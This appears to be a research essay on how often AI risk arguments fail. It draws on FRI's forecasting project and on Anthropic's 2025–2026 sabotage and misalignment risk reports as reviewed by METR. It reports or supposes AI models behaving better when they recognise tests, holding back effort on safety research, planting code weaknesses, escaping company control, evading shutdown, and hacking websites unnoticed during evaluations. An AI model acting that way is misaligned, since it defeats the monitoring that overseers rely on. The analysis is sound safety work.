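In their example, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that by 2030 AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. She would raise her estimate of catastrophe to 28% if it did and lower it to 15.7% if it didn't. With logarithms to base 10, the question of whether AI will show this by 2030 scores 0.0045. An oracle that told her whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.217, so the question scores about 2% as much as the oracle. A question about an event that would sharply raise her estimate scores close to zero if she thinks the event is almost impossible.

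The other score, the value of discrimination, is how much closer two people would be, on average, once they knew the answer. The best question on this score was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown in the wild. This was the most useful question for 49 of the 121 pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant, counting both the quick and the careful version. The table gives the middle pair's forecasts, under the aliases FRI assigned.

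| | Blake (skeptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that METR finds the capabilities | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Chance of catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if METR finds them | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Chance of catastrophe if it doesn't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

If METR found the capabilities, Yael and Blake would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly would. Their forecasts would move closer only if METR found nothing. Rosenberg and colleagues used a compromise between the two forecasts, a 22% chance that METR finds the capabilities, and calculated that learning the result would remove 5.35% of the disagreement on average. They gave the new gap as 21.48 points, apparently by taking 5.35% off the original 22.7. But that percentage comes from a logarithmic measure. Averaging the gaps under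 the two outcomes directly gives about 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.5%.

Even this small reduction depends on the compromise. A consistent forecaster can't expect to become less worried on average, because the current forecast should already allow for that. With Yael's own 31.5%, the expected gap is still 22.7 points. Consistency also limits how likely Blake can consider a large increase. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to later putting it at 1%.

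The low score is therefore weak evidence about whether trust in arguments matters. A question can remove most of a disagreement only if the two sides give very different chances of a particular answer and agree on what that answer would imply. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary pair for whom one question would remove 99.3% of the disagreement. Both would put extinction at 90% if AI caused explosive economic growth by 2030, and below 1% otherwise, but one gives such growth a 1% chance and the other 44%. The soundness of the danger argument could be a crux of this kind, but it is hard to think of anything that could happen by 2030 to settle it.

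### Evidence that trust matters

The concerned participants were more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps. Skeptics tended to think such arguments were a poor guide to the future, and Blake said that "reality usually overwhelms theory" when the two meet.

Some of the forecasts fit this description. If METR found the dangerous capabilities, the median skeptic's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%. If experts chosen by the concerned side agreed that someone had found a theoretical solution to the alignment problem, the concerned median would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic wouldn't move. If prominent alignment researchers halved their own estimates, the concerned median would fall to 6%, but the skeptics gave this no weight either. The last two questions depend on the opinions of people the skeptics didn't trust, so they are partly about trust in experts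 rather than in arguments.

The gap also varies with the type of catastrophe, as one would expect if the skeptics distrusted the argument about AI's goals.

| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction unintentionally | 3% | 0.01% |
| People use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| People's misuse of AI causes a large fall in well-being | 2% | 4% |

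The concerned forecasters' figure is 600 times the skeptics' in the first row, but only about 17 times in the third, where the bad intentions come from people. Both rows involve killing everyone, so doubts about whether that is possible don't easily explain why the ratios differ.

The skeptics may still have accepted the argument's structure and disputed one of its probabilities. They tended to agree that AI could develop goals that lead to extinction, but saw no compelling reason to think such goals were much more likely than others. As with Carlsmith's six premises, this is a dispute about argument failure only if the probabilities are part of the argument.

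Not every demonstration would persuade them, either. One question was whether researchers would publish at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models showing instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same useful things, such as resources and their own survival. Instrumental convergence is a central premise of the danger argument, but the answer had no informational value for the median member of either group. One concerned participant thought it would be easy to demonstrate. After a positive finding from METR, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would be 1%. If that skeptic accepts a 50% risk when the argument is sound and 0.1% when it isn't, the estimate implies less than a 2% chance that the argument is sound. Either the finding would confirm only a small part of the argument, or the skeptic doesn't accept the 50% figure.

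Asking participants how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument were sound would have been more direct, but this was not among the questions FRI scored. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, proposes asking separately how strong the evidence is for a risk and against it. The answers would help distinguish a skeptic who has good evidence of safety from one who has merely heard no convincing evidence of danger.

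### Slow change and hard-to-kill humans

Different expectations about the speed of change explain a good part of the gap. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in over 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. The median probability was 90% among the skeptics and 88% among the concerned. But they disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median date was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among the skeptics, and three of the 11 skeptics answered "never".

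The skeptics expected robots to lag behind software, some important tasks to still need people, and society to respond to signs of danger. Their median estimate of the chance that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely was 20.4%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

At a participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a broader set of harms over a thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in well-being.

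| Period in which AI causes one of these harms | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Any time in the thousand years | 40% | 30% |

(The periods don't add up to the totals because each figure is a separate median.)

The skeptics' 30% forecast is the best evidence against distrust of arguments as the main explanation, because people who thought every argument for danger worthless would have little reason to give such a high number. But the skeptics could have reached 30% without believing that AI will develop dangerous goals. The outcomes in the forecast include harm from human misuse, and the skeptics thought misuse was more likely to cause a fall in well-being by 2100 than the concerned group did. A thousand-year forecast for extinction caused by AI's own goals would be a better test.

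The difficulty of killing everyone explains less of the gap than the skeptics suggest. When FRI asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the concerned group's median was 32% and the skeptics' was 1%. That 32-fold difference is much smaller than the roughly 170-fold difference for existential catastrophe, but the groups still disagree widely about events that hundreds of millions of people might survive.

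Distrust of long arguments is also hard to separate from a belief in slow timelines. Someone who rejects a long argument about the future still needs a forecast, and the skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. In the formula, that assumption is part of their fallback.

### Long arguments and precedent

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project argued that the concerned group needs longer arguments because it has to explain why the future will break with precedent, while skeptics can point out that nothing like this has ever happened. If so, the concerned group's reliance on theory might be a result of its position rather than the reason for it.

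Another commenter thought this was probably true but didn't help the concerned side, since long, complex arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter wrote that if an argument fails to move smart people with good forecasting records, that is an extremely strong sign that it isn't good enough. This commenter is right about reliability, because a 30-step argument is just as likely to fail when no shorter one is available. But the first commenter's point still weakens the claim that the two groups reason differently in general. A good test of that claim would be a topic on which the skeptics were the ones predicting a break with precedent.

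In the tournament, experts gave higher estimates than superforecasters for every extinction risk, including nuclear weapons and biological threats, but the difference was much larger for AI. The two groups may differ in general outlook, but that can't fully explain the gap.

It is also unclear which side precedent favors. Skeptics cited humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group cited the large mammals that died out on most continents after a more intelligent species arrived. The concerned group also reversed the usual complaint about long chains of argument, arguing that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive.

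### What 22 people can show

Each group had only 11 people, and FRI chose them because they disagreed. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended some of the concerned participants. The results are therefore about why two strongly opposed groups still disagree, and can't show how common either view is. When Rosenberg and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples of 11 from the existing participants, much of the skeptics' ranking of questions turned out to be noise.

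The conditional forecasts were also unstable. In a ten-minute forecast, the concerned group's median probability of existential catastrophe, if AI had caused two escalating disasters by 2030, was 37%. When participants spent about an hour on the question, the median was 17%, lower than their median if no such disasters happened. Some may have expected the disasters to provoke a useful response, but a forecast that changes this much with further thought is weak evidence.

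Failure to converge is not unusual in such projects. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports how scholars who had taken part in one answered when asked whether they or their opponents had shifted their beliefs. About 34% described a shift, 24% described none and 41% said it was complicated.

### Since 2023

The METR question apparently remains open, and runs until the end of 2030. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that one of its models had hacked Hugging Face during a test is relevant, but the question requires an evaluator to conclude that models have all three capabilities. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought that one of the criteria would be much harder to meet than the rest for models that need specialised hardware, and would take a team of human engineers. There seem to be no new estimates of existential risk from the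 11 skeptics, so we can't tell whether the 2026 incidents changed their minds about the risk.

Another 2023 question was whether AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2030. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) later reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

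In 2023 the median skeptic gave AI a 20% chance of solving one of the most famous problems in mathematics, compared with 10% in the concerned group. The median skeptic did not expect such a breakthrough to change their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. This counts against the idea that the two sides disagree mainly about what AI can do.

Superforecasters as a group have since become less cautious about AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey from April and May, defined artificial general intelligence as a commercial system able to outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Both superforecasters and experts gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Assuming that happens, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047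 and the median expert in 2050. Over nine months, superforecasters also raised their forecasts of AI's impact by 2040 about twice as much as experts did.

If different timelines explained most of the gap in risk estimates, that gap should now be closing, but the survey's published highlights include no estimate of existential risk. The survey also ended two months before OpenAI disclosed the hack. Its experts come from a broader group than the concerned participants of 2023, so their agreement with superforecasters doesn't mean that the original opponents would agree.

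FRI has also begun to score the tournament's short-term forecasts. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and finds that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall. Both groups expected slower progress in AI than occurred. In 2022 the median superforecaster expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median expert in 2030. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that outcome a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

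According to Longterm Wiki, superforecasters gave the AI advances that happened an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%. Counting only the advances that happened favours whoever gives higher probabilities, so this isn't a fair test of accuracy. The Olympiad result is still a reason for skeptics to expect faster progress. It is much weaker evidence about what goals an AI would have, and a skeptic could come to expect AI dominance several centuries earlier than 2450 while still distrusting the argument that such an AI would kill everyone.

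## Argument failure in AI developers' own risk reports

The forecasters disagreed mainly about AI systems that nobody has built yet, but developers also have to judge the systems they already run. Since October 2025, Anthropic has published safety arguments, like those in the collider reports, that its current models are very unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of these arguments and Anthropic has corrected some, so they provide a small record of how often such arguments fail and how the failures affect their conclusions.

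### From the pilot report to Opus 4.6

The first report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), was practice for obligations Anthropic expected to take on later. It covered sabotage risk, the chance that a model acting against its developers' intentions would contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The report rated this risk "very low, but not fully negligible", based on what Claude Opus 4 could do, how it behaved and which safeguards limited it. Evan Hubinger, one of two Anthropic colleagues who reviewed the report, later estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills everyone. His estimate was about future systems, so it doesn't contradict the rating. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the report's conclusion.

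In February 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 almost the same rating, "very low but not negligible". METR agreed again, but its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) called the reasoning weak in several places. The main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, which tests whether the model behaves as its developers intend. A model that recognises a test may behave better than in ordinary use. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there was more.

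This is a possible model error, because the analysis treats behaviour in tests as a fair sample of behaviour in use. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help much. If an AI model recognises nine tests in ten, 1,000 clean results provide about as much evidence as 100 from tests it doesn't recognise, and less if it recognises the tests that matter most.

Anthropic's next document, *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), covered a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Three days after publishing it, Anthropic made two corrections that narrowed its claims. The first was that testers had tried to defeat one key component of the monitoring system, not the whole system. The second was that some paragraphs about future risk applied only to failures like those already found in this model.

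### A survey of sixteen employees

In February Anthropic also published its first full Risk Report, which rated four threats. One was automated research. AI that could do research by itself might speed up technology faster than governments and companies could adapt, or might pursue dangerous goals of its own while doing the work. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated this risk "very low" for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. The argument had four steps:

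1. Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, even after three months of modest improvements to the tools around it.
2. It therefore could not fully automate AI research.
3. AI research is a good early indicator for other fields, so it could not automate those either.
4. The risk of a catastrophe from automated research was therefore very low.

Anthropic's models were too capable for most of the tests that might have supported the first step, so it rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 40% and one who put it at 0.1% would have given the same answer, so even a unanimous result would have been compatible with a 40% chance. METR recommended adding an option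 for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

Five of the 16 participants had first chosen a higher answer. Anthropic contacted those five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had, on reflection, come to think less of the model's abilities. One of them never answered directly, but Anthropic still wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR (2026) pointed out in the original version of the review that this counted a missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to correct the wording and dropped the complaint from the updated version.

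The miscount is a calculation error, and one answer in 16 makes little difference when each of the other 15 could mean anything from 0% to 49%. The follow-up is more worrying, because employees can misread a question in either direction and checking only the alarming answers removes mistakes in only one. METR called this a minor issue and had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone. But the survey's opening line also described the survey as one of the company's main inputs for ruling a danger threshold in or out, and a heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

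The later steps also have gaps. AI might run every experiment and write all the code while people only choose the direction of the research. Research would then not be fully automated, but progress could still speed up enormously. METR thought AI research would probably be automated before other dangerous fields, but wanted an explicit argument for this.

When rating the individual claims, METR's reviewers agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research and that the risk was very low, but they were uncertain whether the first claim was enough to establish the second.

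### Accepting the conclusion without the argument

METR's reviewers would probably have rejected the conclusion if they had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone. They accepted it because of their own tests of Opus 4.6, and because months of public use had produced no credible report of the model automating any field that mattered. In the formula, the argument-failure probability was close to 1, so the overall probability was close to the fallback probability, which the outside evidence made very low.

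Months of uneventful use are strong evidence against a danger only if someone would probably have noticed it. Suppose you start with a 5% chance that a model can automate research, and think that if it could, there is a 90% chance that somebody would have credibly reported it by now. The lack of reports lowers your estimate to about 0.5%. If you instead start with a 5% chance that the model is secretly sabotaging its work, and think there is only a 10% chance that anyone would have noticed, the lack of reports lowers your estimate only to about 4.5%. METR also gave some weight to uneventful use in the March review of sabotage risk, where it deserves less.

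The outside evidence also came too late to inform Anthropic's decision to release Opus 4.6 in February, because the model had not yet had months of public use. The fallback was higher then, so the risk estimate depended more on the argument being sound.

METR's label "significant" doesn't show whether an argument nearly succeeded or whether it failed and other evidence supported the conclusion. METR calls a flaw "critical" only if it makes METR disagree with the report's main conclusion, and it found no critical flaws. The reviewers added that without the outside evidence they would have asked for much more information and might have called some of the flaws critical. A flaw's label therefore depends partly on how much other evidence supports the conclusion. Grading the argument and the outside evidence separately would fix this.

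### A gap in February's biological assessment

Anthropic's second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026, changed one of February's ratings. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a safeguard against the use of models for biological weapons did not cover the platforms on which outside contractors rate and test the models for eleven months. Anthropic wrote that February's assessment "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". It now rates the risk at that time as low rather than very low.

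A later search of the conversations flagged 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, and Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap raised the real-world risk.

The new rating is reasonable even though nothing bad seems to have happened. The February report was supposed to give the risk at the time, and anyone who had known about the gap would have rated the risk higher.

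Anthropic also concluded that there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". Such a finding could substantially raise the probability of argument failure. Suppose there is a 10% chance that half of a company's reports overlook something serious, and a 90% chance that only one in 20 does. Any given report then has a 9.5% chance of containing such a gap. Once somebody finds a gap in one report, the chance that the next report contains one rises to about 29%, unless the company has fixed the cause.

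The table sorts the main flaws by type.

| Argument | Flaw | Type | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Opus 4.6 | The model may behave better when it recognises a test | Model | None |
| Automated research | A missing survey answer counted as a "no" | Calculation | None |
| Automated research | The lowest survey answer ran from 0% to 50% | Model (poor input) | None, because of outside evidence |
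| Automated research | Partial automation left out | Model (missing route) | None, because of outside evidence |
| Biological weapons | Contractor platforms left out | Model (missing route) | Very low to low |

The table contains no theory errors, but only because there is no established theory of how AI systems behave that the arguments could use. The one calculation error was harmless. Most of the problems came from things the analysts left out, as in the early reactor studies.

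Of the four ratings in the February report, METR found the evidence for one inadequate, and Anthropic later changed another. Four ratings is a tiny sample, and neither failure led to a disaster. Still, the result suggests that the failure probability for this kind of argument is closer to one in two than to the one in a thousand that Ord and colleagues considered optimistic for science. If the overall risk has to stay below 1 in 10,000, a failure probability of one in a thousand allows the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails to be as high as 10%, while a failure probability of one in two requires it to be below 1 in 5,000.

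### Why "very low" became "low"

The August report also raised the rating for misalignment, which replaced the sabotage category, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributed the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but said its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". According to The Next Web, senior people at the company had argued on both sides.

Choosing a higher rating than the argument supports follows from the formula. "Very low" is the reported figure, which assumes that the argument is sound, and "low" is the overall probability. Suppose the reported figure is 1 in 100,000 and the fallback is 1%. With a 1% chance that the argument fails, the overall probability is about 1 in 9,100. If the incidents raise that chance to 5%, the overall probability rises to about 1 in 2,000, even though the argument itself hasn't changed.

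Anthropic gave no such figures, so outsiders cannot tell whether its doubts raised the estimate by half or a hundredfold.

### Covered and uncovered routes

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August divides the risk into three parts:

total risk = covered routes + uncovered routes + deliberately engineered misalignment

The eight covered routes are ways a model might cause a catastrophe without anyone having designed it to. They include holding back effort on safety research, planting weaknesses in code, corrupting the training data of later models, escaping from the company's control, and undermining decisions inside governments. For each kind of misalignment, the risk is the chance that it exists, times the harm it would do, times the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent.

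Six of the report's eight main claims deal with the eight routes it covers, and they fill about 36 pages. Claim 7, "Threat modeling is sufficient", is the claim that the list of routes is complete, and it takes about two pages. The main argument for it is that Anthropic's staff looked hard for routes and found these eight.

Because the total risk is the sum of the three parts, further work on the covered routes can't reduce it below the risk from the uncovered ones. If the covered routes carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the uncovered ones 1 in 1,000, eliminating the risk from the covered routes would lower the total by about 1%.

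The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the list useful but rejects Claim 7. A company that lists eight dangers and explains how it has dealt with each has learned little about a ninth. The eight would be informative only if they worked like a held-out test, with problems the designers of the safeguards had never seen. Success on such problems would be some evidence that the safeguards could handle unexpected dangers.

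Another of thezvi's objections is that the section considers only harm that a model does on purpose and leaves out honest mistakes and careless code. In thezvi's view, the failures at OpenAI that led to the hack of Hugging Face were mostly unintentional. February's report had defined the threat more broadly, to include harm done "inadvertently" and "more innocent mistakes in particularly high-stakes situations". The estimates of "very low" in February and "low" in August therefore cover different sets of events, and the increase for a fixed set might be larger.

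The overall rating of "very low" also conflicts with Claim 8, which rates the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". As thezvi notes, the total risk can't be lower than one of its parts. Anthropic may have meant that its arguments support "very low" only for the routes they cover. Numerical estimates would have made this ambiguity obvious.

Part of the case for the covered routes is that a misaligned model would have to try many times to do serious harm, and that somebody would notice at least one attempt. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of being noticed, there would be a 96% chance of catching at least one in 30. But the same gap in monitoring can hide every attempt. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, according to thezvi. Nobody noticed until a review prompted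 by the events at OpenAI. This shows that a very large number of chances to notice a problem can all fail for the same reason, though it doesn't refute the claim, because an evaluation isn't the same as everyday use inside the company.

A reviewer could test the completeness claim by asking a second team to list the routes before seeing Anthropic's list. Suppose each team lists eight routes and six of them match. A standard method for estimating animal populations from two rounds of trapping gives a total of 8 × 8 / 6, or about 11, of which the teams have found ten. If only two match, the estimate is 32, of which they have found 14. A small overlap would therefore be alarming, but a large one is weaker evidence of completeness than the estimate suggests, because two teams with similar backgrounds will tend to think of the same routes.

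### Who checked the August report

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) came out in October. The reviewers describe it as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expect different terms in future.

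A review of this kind can find a weak inference or an arithmetic error, but it is much less likely to find an omission like the contractor platforms. The February report didn't discuss them as a source of risk, so a reviewer would have had to think of them and then ask the company how its safeguards worked there.

Anthropic also asked one of its own models, Mythos 5, to review the draft, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The 24-minute review described the section as candid and largely faithful, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that Anthropic had redacted an important incident in full. Anthropic agreed that the criticisms were fair, and published the report without addressing them in detail.

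Mythos 5 had access that outsiders lacked, and its criticisms were useful. Its approval should count for less, because it was one of the models under assessment. If it had been hiding dangerous goals, the safety argument and the review would probably both have failed.

### What a word scale hides

Anthropic (2026) says its Risk Reports "quantify risk". But its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the reports to assess each threat and the overall risk without requiring any figures. The February report's summary gives its four ratings only in words: "very low" once, "very low but not negligible" twice, and "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

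Neither "low" nor "very low" has a strict definition, as thezvi points out. Two readers could both agree with the report even if one took "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in a million. The terms also don't specify a time period, which matters because a risk of 1 in 1,000 every six months adds up to about 2% over ten years.

Some of the ratings mix up the size of a risk with confidence in the estimate. In August, Anthropic was less confident than before in its assessment of automated research, because its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities", as quoted in Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A probability would already include that doubt, whereas readers of a "low, but less confident" rating have to decide how much to raise the estimate to account for it.

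The August report does give numbers for one threat, new biological and chemical weapons. Thezvi reports that Anthropic puts the chance that a given group attempts to develop such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each group. The range cited for the whole threat is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what ten such groups would give.

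The two ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. If every order of magnitude within it is equally likely, the average is about 1 in 300, because the highest values contribute most to it. These numbers describe the threat itself, and Anthropic's models may add a smaller amount of risk. Even so, many people would consider the top of the range too high to call "low". By Anthropic's own measure, a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as COVID-19 means hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage. A chance of 1 in 50 per decade is about 0.2% per year, a fifth of that chance, but the events in question would be at least ten times as damaging.

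The numbers also led to a better debate. On weapons, thezvi could object to particular inputs, such as the 5% to 20% chance that a finished weapon gets used, which thezvi considers far too low given the history of accidents. On misalignment, thezvi would be inclined to say "medium" where Anthropic says "low", and readers can't tell how far apart the two are or which premise they disagree on.

Other developers rely on named levels too. Axios reported that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because the company could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. Google DeepMind's safety framework uses "critical capability levels". These levels describe what a model can do, not the probability that it will contribute to a catastrophe, which also depends on who uses it and how well the safeguards work.

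METR ran a pilot assessment of misalignment risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, according to URIBurner's summary, *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026). METR listed the indirect undermining of human control as outside its scope. Naming an excluded risk is better than claiming to have covered everything, because readers then know they have to allow for it in their own estimates.

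### What laws and audits require

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, but it doesn't require developers to estimate how likely one is. Starting in January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require safety frameworks and 72-hour incident reports from large developers, The Paypers reported in November. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for risk estimates but allows them to be qualitative.

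According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

How much an audit reveals about argument failure depends on what the auditors examine. Anthropic's policy already provides for a third-party review about once a year, but it covers procedure and not substance. The reviewers could confirm that the company ran its survey, wrote its report on time and sent it to the board, without noting that the lowest answer on the survey went up to 50%.

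The policy requires a full outside review of a report's reasoning only if the report covers models that have crossed the threshold for automated research and is so heavily redacted that outsiders can't judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, can also request a review, but The Next Web reported in August that the Trust had not done so. Anthropic's next Risk Report is due by mid-February 2027.

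### Three numbers to dispute

A company that wanted to submit figures would first have to say what counts as a catastrophe, which models and what period the estimate covers, and whether the figure is for the company's own contribution or the whole industry's. It could then separately state the reported figure, the argument-failure probability and the fallback probability.

Suppose a company estimates that the risk over the next six months is 1 in 100,000 if its argument is sound and 1 in 1,000 if the argument fails, and it gives the argument a 5% chance of failing. Three reviewers each think one of these numbers is ten times too low.

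| | Reported figure | Failure probability | Fallback | Overall probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17,000 |
| First reviewer | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 6,900 |
| Second reviewer | 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Third reviewer | 1 in 100,000 | 5% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,000 |

On a word scale, all four reviewers might write "low". If they compare numbers instead, they can see that the reported figure matters least, although most of a risk report is about it. They can also see what evidence would help resolve each disagreement. The second reviewer should look for missing routes and past errors. The third should ask what else would prevent a disaster if the main argument were worthless. For Opus 4.6, the evidence on this came from METR's tests and the months of public use.

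The company has to state where it counts the risk from uncovered routes. If a sound argument must cover every important route, then missing one is an argument failure, and its risk belongs in the fallback. Adding a separate term for uncovered routes would then count that risk twice.

Companies might resist publishing these numbers because they would look more precise than they are, or because journalists could put the worst of them in a headline. Ranges would address the first worry, and Anthropic has already published one whose upper end is 400 times its lower end. Companies could also choose figures that flatter them, which they can already do with words.

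But a reviewer could check one of the three, the chance that an argument fails. Nobody can test a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe against a handful of reports, whereas failed arguments turn up within months. If Anthropic had given each of its four February arguments an independent 5% chance of failing, the chance of two or more failures would have been about 1.4%. By August, a reviewer could have told the company that 5% was probably too low.
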